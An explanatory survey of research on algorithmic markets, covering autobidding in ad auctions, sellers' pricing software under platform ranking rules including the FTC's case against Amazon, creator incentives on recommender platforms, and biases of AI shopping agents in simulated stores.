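Minimum prices use up a bidder's spare money. If bidder 1 has to pay at least 80 cents for A, it can't afford B. To set these minimums, the platform needs a good estimate of each advertiser's value. If a minimum is above the true value, the slot may go unsold. *Robust Auction Design in the Auto-bidding World* (2021) reports that well-chosen minimum prices can increase both revenue and total value.

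Randomness makes it more expensive to take a slot from the bidder who values it most. Under Mehta's rule, the higher of two bidders wins outright only if its bid is at least about 1.7 times the other. Otherwise it gets the slot 60% of the time and the lower bidder gets it 40%. A bidder that wins outright pays about 12% more than the other's bid. Bidder 1 would therefore pay $1.12 to be sure of winning B, more than the $1.01 it can spend. But the rule sometimes gives a slot to the wrong bidder by chance, so the overall improvement is small. This improvement disappears as the number of bidders grows, and Liaw and colleagues showed that the same is true of practically any auction that uses only the bids.

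The price of anarchy describes the worst case, and ordinary markets may do much better. Aggarwal and colleagues report simulations by Deng and others, using artificial data, in which first-price auctions produced more total value than second-price-style auctions even when bidders used several multipliers, though the advantage shrank as bidders used more multipliers.

Many markets have both good and bad equilibria. In the example, if bidder 2 bids $1.50 for B and bidder 1 bids 50 cents, neither can gain by changing, and the total value is $2. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* that finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard, so a platform that wanted to steer bidders there has no known method of calculating it efficiently for every large market. Even deciding whether a market has an equilibrium that achieves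 slightly more than half of the best possible value is NP-hard. Their proof uses specially built markets, so real ones could be easier.

### When autobidders react to one another

The way bidders adjust their bids affects whether they reach an equilibrium and which one they reach. Paes Leme and colleagues studied autobidders that follow the thermostat-like rule in second-price auctions. In their simplest market, bidder 1 values two slots at 2 and 1, and bidder 2 values them at 1 and 2. If both use a multiplier of 2, each wins the slot it values more and pays 2, which equals its value for that slot.

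This balance is fragile, because a small early difference in multipliers can decide which bidder wins both slots. If bidder 2's multiplier rises to 2.1, bidder 1 has to pay 2.1 for a slot worth 2, so it lowers its multiplier. Bidder 2's slot then becomes cheaper, and it uses the savings to raise its multiplier further. Eventually bidder 2 wins both slots, paying 3 for slots worth 3, and the total value falls from 4 to 3.

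Two bidders always settle somewhere if their multipliers stay bounded and each slot is a tiny part of the market, but three may not. Suppose there are three slots, and each is worth 2 to one bidder and 1 to another:

1. Bidder 1 raises its multiplier, which makes bidder 2's favourite slot more expensive.
2. Bidder 2 is now overspending and lowers its multiplier, which makes bidder 3's favourite slot cheaper.
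3. Bidder 3 has money to spare and raises its multiplier, which makes bidder 1's favourite slot more expensive.
4. Bidder 1 lowers its multiplier, and the same changes follow in the opposite direction.

The bids keep going up and down. The same happens with five bidders arranged in a ring, while four bidders settle into a pattern of alternating high and low multipliers. Overspending and underspending cancel out over time, so every bidder still meets its target on average, and an advertiser who checks only monthly totals would not notice the swings.

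First-price auctions avoid this problem if each bidder uses one multiplier, because all multipliers move to 1. In one simulated market, letting the winner's own bid determine about 15% of the price was enough to avoid it. But as with the price of anarchy, this result may not hold for software that uses different multipliers for different slots.

Bids can also become chaotic, so that a tiny difference at the start leads to completely different bids later. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, used the same two-bidder market but had the software adjust in separate steps. If both bidders start with the same multiplier m, each step changes it to

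new m = m × e^(η(2 − m))

where η sets the size of the steps. With η = 0.9, the multiplier settles at 2. With η at about 1.1, it can alternate between 1 and 3 forever. With η = 1.5, it jumps around irregularly. If it starts at 1.00, it is 0.45 after seven steps, but if it starts at 1.01, it is 0.73.

This particular chaos should be easy to avoid, because it requires large steps and multipliers below 1. A sensible value-maximising autobidder with only a return target would never use a multiplier below 1, because it would lose slots that cost less than they are worth. If the software can't go below 1, the multiplier alternates between two values. Chaos can also occur with smooth adjustment and multipliers that stay above 1, as in a more complicated market designed to behave like Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for its chaotic voltages. This example shows that chaos is possible in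 principle, but gives little indication of how often it occurs in real ad markets.

The effect of instability on total value also varies. In the two-bidder market, average total value stayed at 4 despite the chaos, while in another market it fell well below the equilibrium level. Under some adjustment rules, the average is at least half of the best possible value even if bids never settle. Forecasting may be the more practical problem, because a platform can't rely on a simulation to predict individual bids in a chaotic market.

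### Platforms that also run the bidding software

The platform that sells the ad slots often runs the autobidder too, so it spends its customers' money on its own product. Aggarwal and colleagues note that when every autobidder spends up to its limit, the platform's revenue equals everything the advertisers said they were willing to pay. An advertiser then makes a profit only if it has asked for a higher return than it needs to break even.

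A return target partly protects the advertiser from a platform that can change the auction rules after seeing the bids. Suppose the advertiser's software bids 80 cents in a second-price auction and the best rival bid is 50 cents. The platform could set a minimum price of 79 cents and take nearly all of the advertiser's profit. With a return target, the platform can still raise the price of individual slots, but the advertiser's average return can't fall below the target.

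According to Aggarwal and colleagues, Perlroth and Mehta found that if advertisers can't trust the platform to keep to its rules, even profit-maximising advertisers prefer to set a target. The platform benefits too, because advertisers without a target would lower their bids so much that it would earn less.

The concern is realistic. Jerry Dischler, then a senior Google advertising executive, testified at a US antitrust trial in 2023 that Google had changed its search auctions in ways that raised prices by as much as 5% for the average advertiser, and perhaps 10% for some searches.

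But meeting a target doesn't show whether the software could have bought the same sales for less. The shop in the first example could meet its target with slots A and B alone, at a much better return, but a platform has a strong incentive to buy C for it as well. The advertiser could use an outside company's autobidder, but the platform may have data about its users that the outside company lacks.

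Google researchers wrote much of the theory in this field, including the papers by Aggarwal and colleagues, Paes Leme and colleagues, and Liaw and colleagues. Anyone can check their proofs, but their employer's interests may have influenced which questions they studied. The theory covers total value and platform revenue much more than advertisers' profits.

### Agencies that bid for rivals

An advertising agency that bids for several competing advertisers has an incentive to lower auction prices, because its clients pay them. Suppose a slot in a second-price auction is worth 80 cents to one client, 60 cents to another and 30 cents to an outside bidder. If the clients bid separately, the first wins and pays 60 cents. If one agency bids for both, it can keep the second client's bid below 30 cents, and the first pays only 30 cents. The second client would have lost the auction anyway, and the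 agency can lower the first client's bid in auctions where the second client's value is higher. A minimum price of 50 cents would limit the saving to 10 cents.

Evidence of this effect comes from real auctions. In *From Mad Men to Maths Men* (2021), Decarolis and Rovigatti studied nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions. They grouped the keywords into sets treated as separate markets, and used mergers and acquisitions among agencies to estimate what happens when fewer agencies control the bidding. The average increase in concentration from these deals reduced Google's revenue by about 11%.

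A larger agency also has more data and may bid better, which could lower prices even if none of its clients were rivals, so softer competition between clients may not explain all of that reduction. Still, the estimate is consistent with the simulations described earlier, in which a shared agency reduced a search engine's revenue. A similar concern arises when competing sellers use the same pricing vendor, which has already led to court cases.

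### Comparing bidding software

*Autobidding Arena* (Pudovikov, Khirianova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether autobidders that learn by trial and error do better than simple formulas and controllers, using auction data that a large e-commerce company had released for a competition. Each of 48 sellers had a budget of 10,000 to spend over 48 periods, with thousands of second-price auctions in each period.

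The simple methods did better overall. When the researchers tuned them to win as many clicks as possible, one of the best multiplied each slot's predicted chance of a click by a constant, much like the single multiplier above. The best of the four reinforcement learners won about 15,600 clicks at an average cost of 0.42. The others won between 5,000 and 12,800 clicks at about 0.80 each, above the limit of 0.50.

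The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the learners, because the researchers tuned the simple methods on data from an earlier period but mostly ran the learners with settings from the papers that introduced them. Tuning also involved trade-offs, since the methods that won the most auctions did not get the most clicks.

A more serious limitation for studying competing agents is that the rivals' bids came from a fixed record. Rivals didn't respond when a program raised its bids, so the benchmark can't show whether any of these methods would cause the cycles or misallocation described above.

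Platforms often test new bidding software on live auctions by giving it to some advertisers and comparing them with others. This test has a similar weakness if only a few advertisers get it. Suppose the software helps 1% of advertisers win more slots by outbidding the rest. If everyone switches to it, they can't all win more slots, and the main effect may be higher prices. To measure the effect of everyone switching, a platform would have to switch all the advertisers in some separate markets and none in others.

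## Sellers' pricing algorithms on platforms that rank products

A marketplace sells some of its page slots through ad auctions and fills the rest using its own ranking. Sellers' pricing software may learn to compete under one ranking rule and to keep prices high under another, because the rule affects how much a seller earns by cutting its price.

Suppose a lamp costs its seller $20 and sells for $40, as its rivals' lamps do. Of every 1,000 shoppers who see it, 100 buy it, for a profit of $2,000. At $36, 110 of them would buy. Whether the price cut pays depends on what the ranking rewards:

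| What the ranking rewards | Shoppers who see the lamp at $36 | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to price | 1,000 | 110 | $1,760 |
| Low prices | 2,000 | 220 | $3,520 |
| Revenue per shopper | 500 | 55 | $880 |

The last row reflects the fact that the lamp brings in $4.00 per shopper at $40 and $3.96 at $36. A platform that takes a percentage of sales therefore earns slightly more by showing the $40 lamps first.

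### Showing only the cheapest sellers

*Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) examines whether a platform could use its ranking to break up collusion. The simplest rule in the paper shows shoppers only the products with the lowest prices and breaks ties at random.

The rule of showing only the cheapest products works well if sellers compete one round at a time. A seller that charges too much disappears from the page, so prices fall to cost. Shoppers have fewer products to choose from, but they still gain as long as the platform shows more than about 37% of the products. In the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used, the model's formulas imply that showing only the cheaper product would increase consumer surplus, the value shoppers get beyond what they pay, by about 40%.

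If the sellers act as a cartel, the same rule makes shoppers worse off. A cartel with both products on display avoids cutting the price of one partly because the cut would take customers from the other. With only one on display, that reason disappears, and the cartel's most profitable price falls from 1.93 to 1.80. But shoppers have only one product to choose from instead of two, and consumer surplus falls by 11%.

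The rule does little to stop patient sellers from colluding. With one place on the page, two sellers that charge the same price each get it half the time. A seller that undercuts slightly gets it every time and doubles its profit for one round. In the price war that follows, both sellers charge cost and earn nothing, which is a harsher punishment than they could impose on each other without the rule. By the condition derived earlier, collusion is possible if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5, up from about 0.4 when shoppers see both products. The higher threshold hardly matters for software that changes prices every hour, because its δ is close to 1.

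The simulations in Johnson and colleagues' 2020 working paper partly support this. Without any rule, two Q-learners charged 1.68 on average, a little under halfway from the competitive price to the cartel price. When all shoppers saw only one product, the price fell by 7%, but consumer surplus also fell by about 7%.

The rule did better when the products were nearly identical. Without it, the Q-learners charged 1.74 in that case, compared with a competitive price of 1.10. The rule lowered their price by 8%, or 0.14, and raised consumer surplus by 35%. Surplus rose this much because shoppers had been gaining only about 0.30 from each purchase, and they lose little when a nearly identical product disappears.

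These results depend on how the programs learn. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, with 70% of shoppers seeing one product and the others seeing both. Shoppers gained in 83% of the combinations when the products were nearly identical, but in 13% when the products differed more. With three sellers and products that differed more, shoppers never gained.

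### Rewarding a seller for past price cuts

Johnson and colleagues' second rule also depends on past prices. The seller on display keeps its place in later rounds unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set amount, such as 0.30. This makes it hard for rivals to punish a seller that cuts its price.

Suppose two sellers share the cartel profit, so that each earns 0.276 a round on average. One of them undercuts the other slightly, wins the place and then lowers its price to 1.30. The other would have to charge less than 1.00, which is below cost, to take the place back. The first seller can therefore earn 0.283 in every later round, more than its share of the cartel profit. Either seller can do this, however patient they are, so in theory the cartel can't last and competition for the place pushes the price down to cost.

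The Q-learners responded strongly to this rule, although their prices stayed above cost. The table compares the results of both rules with the same market when neither applies:

| Market with two sellers | Only the cheapest seller shown | Past price cuts also rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| More varied products | Price −7%, consumer surplus −7% | Price −18%, consumer surplus +25% |
| Nearly identical products | Price −8%, consumer surplus +35% | Price −15%, consumer surplus +75% |

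The second column of results comes from the best version of the rule, in which a few shoppers (4% or 1%) still saw both products. When nobody saw both, prices rose again. A seller without the place then sold nothing over a wide range of prices, so its software could not tell that a lower price brought it closer to making a sale. The losing bidders in Kolumbus and Nisan's auctions had the same problem. Making the advantage much larger than 0.30 also reduced the benefit to shoppers, probably for the same reason.

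Shoppers gained more when the programs could also remember which seller had the advantage, with consumer surplus up to 50% higher than without a rule. The extra information helped the programs discover that cutting prices was profitable, although the usual worry is that more capable software will collude more. This result also suggests that a platform should tell sellers how such a rule works. With three sellers, the rule raised consumer surplus in 98% of the combinations of learning settings, though only by 13% at the standard setting.

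The 2023 paper explains that rules of this kind stop algorithms from taking turns serving customers and splitting the profits. But such rules treat sellers unequally, because a new seller with slightly lower costs can't win the place unless it undercuts the current holder by more than the set amount. All the products in the model are also equally good, whereas on a real marketplace, ranking by price alone could favour poorly made ones.

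### Recommending for revenue or for shoppers

Most platforms tailor their recommendations to each shopper instead of showing everyone the cheapest product. *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (Xu, Lee and Tan, 2023) adds such a recommender system to the usual experiment with Q-learning sellers. It uses real data to estimate how shoppers search, including the effort of looking at another product. In each round, the sellers set prices, the recommender chooses which products each shopper sees, and the shoppers decide which to examine and whether to buy.

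Sellers charged more when the recommender maximised the platform's revenue than when the platform displayed products at random. They charged competitive prices when it maximised the benefit to shoppers. When the recommender combined the two goals, prices rose with the weight on revenue. Xu and colleagues define collusion by the price level, so these results fit the broad definition of algorithmic collusion, but they don't by themselves show that the sellers punished price cuts.

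Showing more products did not always help shoppers, even when the recommender was designed to benefit them. Suppose a platform has ten lamps. If it shows each shopper two, few shoppers see an overpriced lamp, so its seller's software learns to charge less. If it shows eight, the overpriced lamp usually still appears, and shoppers who particularly like its design buy it anyway. The larger selection helps shoppers find a lamp they like, but it also weakens the platform's influence on prices.

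Xu and colleagues found that this second effect could outweigh the first when products differed in ways that mattered to shoppers. When the products were very similar, shoppers picked the cheapest one anyway, so a larger selection did not hurt them. This complicates the finding for Johnson and colleagues' simple rule, where hiding products did the most harm when they were varied. Unlike that rule, a recommender that knows a shopper's tastes can hide the lamps that this shopper wouldn't have wanted.

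### Amazon's featured offer and repricing software

When several sellers offer the same product on Amazon, they share one product page. Amazon chooses one seller's offer for the main purchase button and lists the others less prominently. The chosen offer is called the featured offer, though many sellers still use its old name, the Buy Box. Price affects the choice, as do delivery and the seller's record. Because the products are identical and one seller gets most of the attention, Amazon's method resembles the rule that shows only the cheapest seller.

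Many sellers use repricing software to compete for the Buy Box, the offer Amazon features on a product's page. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* compares prices on Amazon before and after sellers adopted such software. Sellers who adopted it lowered their prices by 17% on average, and market prices fell by about 10%, so the software at first made these markets more competitive.

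Companies that make the software responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that rivals will follow. Suppose two sellers each use a rule that undercuts the lowest rival by 10 cents but never goes below $14:

1. The two programs undercut each other until the price reaches $14, and it stays there.
2. One night, when few people are shopping, seller A's software raises its price to $20.
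3. Seller B's rule still says to charge 10 cents less than A, so its price rises to $19.90.
4. In the morning, the two start undercutting each other again from the higher price.

A loses a few sales overnight, but both sellers then earn more until the price returns to $14. B's software follows A's price increase, even though B never decided to cooperate. Musolff found that in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted a resetting strategy. A 10% fall followed by a rise of that size would leave the price roughly where it was before anyone used the software, though the two estimates may not cover the same products.

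The cycles look like the Edgeworth cycles that Klein's Q-learners produced, but Musolff's data better fit a model in which sellers choose one of the few rules their software offers and leave it to run. Limiting the choice of rules makes it easier to sustain high prices, because a seller can't easily switch to a better response when its rival resets its price. The model suggests that the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price, and that prices could rise considerably if more sellers adopted the available tools. Cycles were still rare in the data, even though every product in the sample had at least one seller using repricing software.

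This is some of the best evidence on pricing software in a real market. The programs follow simple rules rather than learning, and they can raise prices without long training. It also shows why rewarding the lowest price isn't enough. As long as B follows A up, a ranking that compares only their current prices treats them the same at $20 as at $14.

### Penalties for lower prices elsewhere

A ranking can also affect prices on other websites. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, sued Amazon over several practices. The FTC says that since 2015 Amazon has denied sellers the featured offer if it finds their product at a lower price elsewhere (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*). The FTC and the states that joined the suit claim that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says the rules are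 about customer trust.

Suppose a seller charges $40 for a lamp on Amazon and pays $12 of that in fees. On its own website, where selling costs only $4, it could charge $32 and still keep the same $28. If it would lose the featured offer on Amazon by doing so, it may prefer to charge $40 on both sites. Amazon shoppers would then find no lower price elsewhere, but only because the ranking had removed the seller's reason to offer a discount.

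A platform may not need to check prices on other websites to have this effect. *Ranking algorithms, learning, and pricing* (Bar-Isaac and Shelegia, 2025) shows that a ranking based on past sales can work like a contract that forbids lower prices elsewhere, because a sale on the seller's own website doesn't improve its position on the platform. Ignoring outside prices can also distort the ranking, because a seller can make its product look popular by steering its customers to the platform.

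### Project Nessie

The suit also covers Project Nessie, an algorithm that set Amazon's own retail prices and did not rank other sellers' products. The FTC (2023) alleges that Nessie's only purpose was to raise prices by manipulating other online stores' pricing algorithms into matching Amazon's increases. Nessie allegedly looked for products where other stores were likely to follow. If Amazon raised a price from $20 to $22 and a rival's software matched it, Amazon could keep the higher price without losing customers to that rival. According to Shepardson at Reuters, the FTC says the algorithm cost US households more than $1 billion.

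In reply to the suit, Amazon says the FTC has confused "common retail practices" with anticompetitive conduct. An Amazon spokesman said in 2023 that the FTC had mischaracterised Nessie. The company said it had used Nessie to stop price matching from driving prices down to unsustainable levels, and had dropped it years earlier because it didn't work as intended. The FTC says Amazon could use it again.

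Both accounts describe software that raises a price when rivals are likely to follow, so knowing how the software worked isn't enough to tell which account is right. It would help to know whether Nessie usually returned prices to their level before a price war or pushed them higher. If the FTC is right, people designed the software to raise prices, so this was not algorithmic collusion even in the broad sense. The other stores' software could have been as simple as a rule to match Amazon's prices.

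Judge John Chun let the FTC's case go ahead in 2024 but dismissed some of the states' claims (Hadero, 2024). In March 2025, New Jersey and Pennsylvania permanently lost their state-law claims over the alleged price-raising project, according to Law360.

Rhodes reports that both sides in the case responded to each other's main pretrial requests on 25 November 2026, with final replies due on 23 December. The judge is due to hear the case without a jury in Seattle from 29 March 2027, but Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether a delay to another trial in California should push that date back.

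### When the platform gains from lower prices

Whether a platform wants lower prices depends partly on how it charges sellers. Suppose 100 shoppers would buy a lamp at $40, and 120 would buy it at $30. A platform that takes 15% of revenue earns $600 at the higher price and $540 at the lower one. A platform that charges $4 per lamp earns $400 at the higher price and $480 at the lower one, so it has a reason to favour cheaper lamps. Amazon takes a share of revenue and also charges per-unit fees for some services, such as delivery, so its incentives are mixed.

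Courthoud's *Algorithmic Collusion on Online Marketplaces* studied a platform whose own reinforcement-learning program chose which products to feature, with the aim of maximising the platform's profit. When the platform's fees depended on the quantity sold, the program prevented collusion among the sellers' algorithms. When the fees depended on the sellers' profits, it made collusion easier without being instructed to.

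Even a platform that takes a share of revenue may want to break up a cartel. Only the sellers pay to make the product, so when production is expensive, their most profitable price can be higher than the price that maximises revenue. In the supplement to their 2023 paper, Johnson and colleagues show that the platform can then gain by pushing prices down. For a product that costs almost nothing to supply, such as a downloaded game, the cartel's most profitable price also nearly maximises revenue, so a platform that cares only about its fees would lose by intervening.

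Low prices may also attract more shoppers. In the 2020 simulations, rewarding past price cuts reduced revenue per shopper, so the platform needed more shoppers to make up for it. Each 1% increase in consumer surplus had to bring in about 0.3% more shoppers when products were nearly identical and 2% more when they were more varied. A 2% increase seems much less likely for a platform that most people already use. A platform with strong competitors has more to gain from low prices than one whose customers have no alternative.

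Advertising adds another conflict, because sellers' ad spending is revenue for the platform but a cost that sellers may pass on to shoppers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) studied software that chose both prices and ad bids. If shoppers compared few products, prices could end up below the competitive level, because the programs also learned to bid less for ads. Suppose each sale costs a seller $10 for the product and $4 for ads. If all sellers bid less and the ad cost falls to $2, they can cut their prices by $1 and still earn $1 more per sale.

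When shoppers compared more products, prices rose above the competitive level. Knowledge at Wharton, a Wharton business school publication, reports that the study found Amazon shoppers typically scan only 15 products. Berman adds that they compare more products when buying electronics than toothpaste. The same pricing software could therefore help shoppers in one category and harm them in another.

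Lower ad bids would reduce the platform's income, so the platform may try to raise them again. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) and 22 states filed a separate suit accusing Amazon of secretly adding surcharges to its ad prices. If such surcharges raise the cost of each sale, sellers have a reason to charge more even when competition between their pricing algorithms is strong.

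## Content creators and sellers competing to be recommended

Video creators on YouTube or TikTok compete for attention through what they make. They can't compete by cutting prices, because watching one more video usually costs nothing extra. Sellers on a marketplace also compete through how they describe their products. Creators and sellers both adapt to the recommender system, which determines who gets seen.

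### Choosing what to make

Many recommender systems describe each user and each item with a list of numbers, and combine the two lists into a score that predicts how much the user will like the item. Suppose each list has only two numbers, one for comedy and one for drama. A comedy fan and a pure comedy are both (1, 0), a drama fan is (0, 1), and an even mix of comedy and drama is (0.71, 0.71). The pure comedy scores 1 for the comedy fan and 0 for the drama fan, while the mix scores 0.71 for both.

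Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, turn this into an "exposure game". Each creator chooses where to place an item and tries to have the system show it to as many users as possible. The chance that a user sees a particular item is

e^(its score ÷ τ) ÷ (the sum of e^(score ÷ τ) over all items)

The number τ reflects how much the system explores. When τ is close to 0, users see only the item with the highest score. When τ is large, the system often shows them other items too.

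Suppose three creators make even mixes, and a fourth is deciding whether to make a pure comedy instead:

| | More exploration (τ = 1) | Less exploration (τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the comedy fan sees the pure comedy | 31% | 86% |
| Chance that the drama fan sees it | 14% | almost 0% |
| Average for a pure comedy | 22.5% | 43% |
| Average for a fourth even mix | 25% | 25% |

With more exploration, the fourth creator does better with a different mix. Exploration makes it harder for a specialist to reach the right audience reliably, so creators have less reason to specialise, although people usually expect it to help unusual content because the system shows that content more often. Hron and colleagues prove that when the level of exploration, τ, is high enough, no creator can gain more than a tiny amount by moving away from the average user's taste. Creators also bunched together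 in their simulations, where 10 or 100 creators competed for users from real film-rating and music-listening data.

They suggest that platforms run such simulations before changing an algorithm. A trial on a small share of users shows how viewers react, but not how creators will change their work months later. The model assumes that creators know the audience well and can place their work exactly where they want, and it treats all items as equally good.

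### When creators specialise

*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models creators who also choose how good to make their work, and better work costs more to produce. The system doesn't explore, so each user sees the item with the highest score.

Take two creators and the same two fans, each worth $1 to the creator who wins them. A film with comedy value a and drama value b costs

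(a² + b²)^(β ÷ 2) dollars

where a higher β means that costs rise faster as quality increases.

If both creators make even mixes, they can't settle on a fixed quality, because either could win both fans by being slightly better. In equilibrium, each spends a random amount between $0 and $2. A creator who spends $1.20 has a 60% chance of beating the other and winning $2, and so breaks even on average.

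Suppose one creator instead spends 50 cents on a pure comedy. If β is 1, the creator wins the comedy fan only 35% of the time and loses 15 cents on average. If β is 4, the creator almost always wins that fan, because the rival would have to spend the full $2 on a mix to please the fan as much. The creator then profits by 50 cents, so the two creators won't both keep making even mixes.

Specialising is the cheaper way to win a fan when β is above 2, because pleasing both fans then costs more than twice as much as pleasing one of them to the same degree. The ratio is 2^(β ÷ 2), which is 1.4 when β is 1 and 4 when β is 4.

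The threshold is higher when tastes are more alike. For two equally large groups whose tastes point in directions separated by an angle θ, it is

β = 2 ÷ (1 − cos θ)

The comedy and drama fans are 90 degrees apart, so the threshold is 2. If they were 60 degrees apart, it would be 4. The threshold does not depend on the number of creators.

With more groups, creators specialise if several works together give a higher product than any single work of the same overall quality. For a single work, the product is each user's score raised to the power β, multiplied across users. For several works, each user's powered scores are averaged over the works before multiplying. In the example with β = 4, a single work that mixes comedy and drama evenly gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, while a pure comedy and a pure drama together give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

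Above the threshold, each of the two creators chooses at random from infinitely many blends of comedy and drama, rather than one making comedy and the other drama. Because they compete less directly, they make a profit on average, which they never do when everyone makes the same kind of work. This isn't collusion, since they would do the same if they competed only once.

### Why effort can fade

These models assume the platform already knows how good each new item is. In practice it has to learn this from viewers, and by then the creator may have uploaded something else. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2026) proves that two standard learning algorithms lead creators to put in less and less effort.

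The first algorithm, Hedge, recommends creators at random but favours those with the best record. Exp3, which also appeared in the auction experiments, works similarly but learns only about the items it has recommended. A learning rate, η, sets how strongly past quality affects recommendations. It normally falls over time so that a few unusual results can't change the recommendations much.

This caution gradually removes the reward for effort. Suppose effort p reduces a creator's utility by p², and the creator values each round at 0.9 times the one before. Under Hedge, effort p today raises the creator's chance of being recommended in each later round by at most ηp. All later rounds together are worth 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9 times as much as the current one. The total gain from effort is therefore at most 9ηp, so a creator will never choose a p above 9η. If η is 1 ÷ √t in round t, that limit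 is 0.9 after 100 rounds, 0.09 after 10,000 and 0.009 after a million.

Raising the learning rate may leave no equilibrium in which all creators put in the same steady effort. Hu and colleagues instead have the platform permanently stop recommending any creator whose effort falls below a set standard. Creators will meet the standard if the effort costs slightly less than 0.9 ÷ (number of creators), the value today of an equal share of the next round's recommendations. With two creators, effort then stays at about 0.67 in every round except the last. If the standard were too high, creators would accept removal rather than keep meeting it.

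With ten creators, the highest workable standard drops to 0.3 because each creator gets a smaller share of the recommendations. A second design avoids this by giving creators different standards, so that they serve different groups of users. Each creator then gets a larger share of its own audience, which makes more effort worthwhile.

The threat of future losses works here much as it does in tacit collusion, except that the platform makes the threat and users benefit. The weak point is the simpler design's assumption that the platform can see the quality of everything creators upload. A real platform sees clicks and viewing times instead, so it might permanently remove a good creator after an unlucky week. Hu and colleagues leave open how to make punishment work when the platform learns only about the items it recommends.

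### Popular creators can discourage new ones

The videos viewers see may affect whether they upload their own. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues tested this on a large video platform for eight days in January 2021. They picked a random 15% of its most popular creators, fewer than 0.05% of all creators, and hid their videos from the recommendations of a tenth of users. Another tenth served as a control group.

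The average popularity of the creators recommended to the first group fell by about 26%. These users spent 1.34% less time watching videos but uploaded 2.71% more of their own. The researchers argue that a feed full of very popular creators makes the competition look too strong. Some users may also have uploaded more because they had less to watch. Their new videos were no less engaging than before, so the extra uploads don't seem to have been mostly low quality.

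A permanent change for all users could have a different effect. The hidden creators still reached most of the platform's users during the experiment, so they had little reason to change their behavior. If they lost much of their audience, they might upload less, and the platform would have to weigh that against the extra videos from other creators.

### Human creators against generative AI

Generative AI adds a competitor that learns from the people it competes with. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, model this as a contest in which each creator's share of the traffic equals its share of all content, adjusted for quality. The amount of AI content depends on the amount of human content available for training:

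AI content = α × (human content)^b

where b is between 0 and 1. If people produce 16 units, α is 1 and b is 0.5, the AI produces 4 units and gets 20% of the traffic. If α doubles, it gets a third.

In one version of the model, creators can replace their own work with AI content at no cost. In the equilibrium Yao and colleagues identify, the creators with the highest production costs switch to AI, while the most efficient keep making their own content. More creators switch when the AI is better or when more creators compete for the same traffic. In simulations, better AI reduced the total output and earnings of human creators, but those who remained earned more on average because they had fewer human rivals.

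When creators cover several topics, the market may never settle. In one example, creator A switches to AI and creator B responds by making less content. The AI then has less to learn from, so A goes back to making its own content. B now switches to AI, and the same thing happens with the roles reversed.

The paper concludes that people and AI can coexist, but this conclusion depends partly on the AI in its model producing nothing if people stop creating. A real AI system keeps what it has already learned, so it could continue to compete after the people whose work it was trained on had given up.

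### AI agents that choose for shoppers

Sellers increasingly have to appeal to software as well as people, because shoppers can ask an AI agent to choose a product for them. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to see what affected the agents' choices.

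All three main models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two. With eight identical products, the researchers' estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left one 37% of the time and the bottom-right one 4% of the time. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference. The position effect also remained when agents received a plain list of product data instead of a web page.

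The agents were less likely to choose products marked as sponsored and more likely to choose those the shop endorsed. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 chose another about 9% of the time. When one was instead rated 0.1 stars higher, how often the agents chose a lower-rated one ranged from never for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 72% of the time for GPT-4o. If agents overlook small price cuts, sellers have less reason to make them, which could weaken price competition even without collusion.

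Sellers can also change their descriptions. Allouah and colleagues gave another AI agent data on competitors' sales and had it rewrite one product's description. A single rewrite clearly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the tests. The average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent, which is large compared with the average share of 12.5% among eight products. But the gain comes from other sellers' shares, and much of it could disappear if every seller rewrote their descriptions.

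A seller's success may also depend on an AI company's decisions. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the agent's preference moved from the bottom row to the top, and market shares changed substantially even though the sellers had done nothing differently.

### When the first offer wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market, where both buyers and sellers use AI agents. Agents for up to 100 customers searched among 300 businesses, such as restaurants. They asked about prices and features like outdoor seating, received offers and paid for one.

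The agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Taking the first offer doesn't hurt the customer if the others are the same. When offers differ, it rewards businesses for replying quickly rather than for charging less or providing something better.

Agents' tendency to accept early offers may also explain why a longer list of search results made customers worse off. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they saw. With a longer list, more of those businesses were a poor match, and an early offer from one of them could end the search.

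Position in the search results mattered much less here than in the mock shop, where its effects were strong. Given three identical businesses, the stronger models chose each about equally often. But the task was different, because these agents could question the businesses before choosing. Position effects therefore seem to depend on both the model and how the market presents its options.

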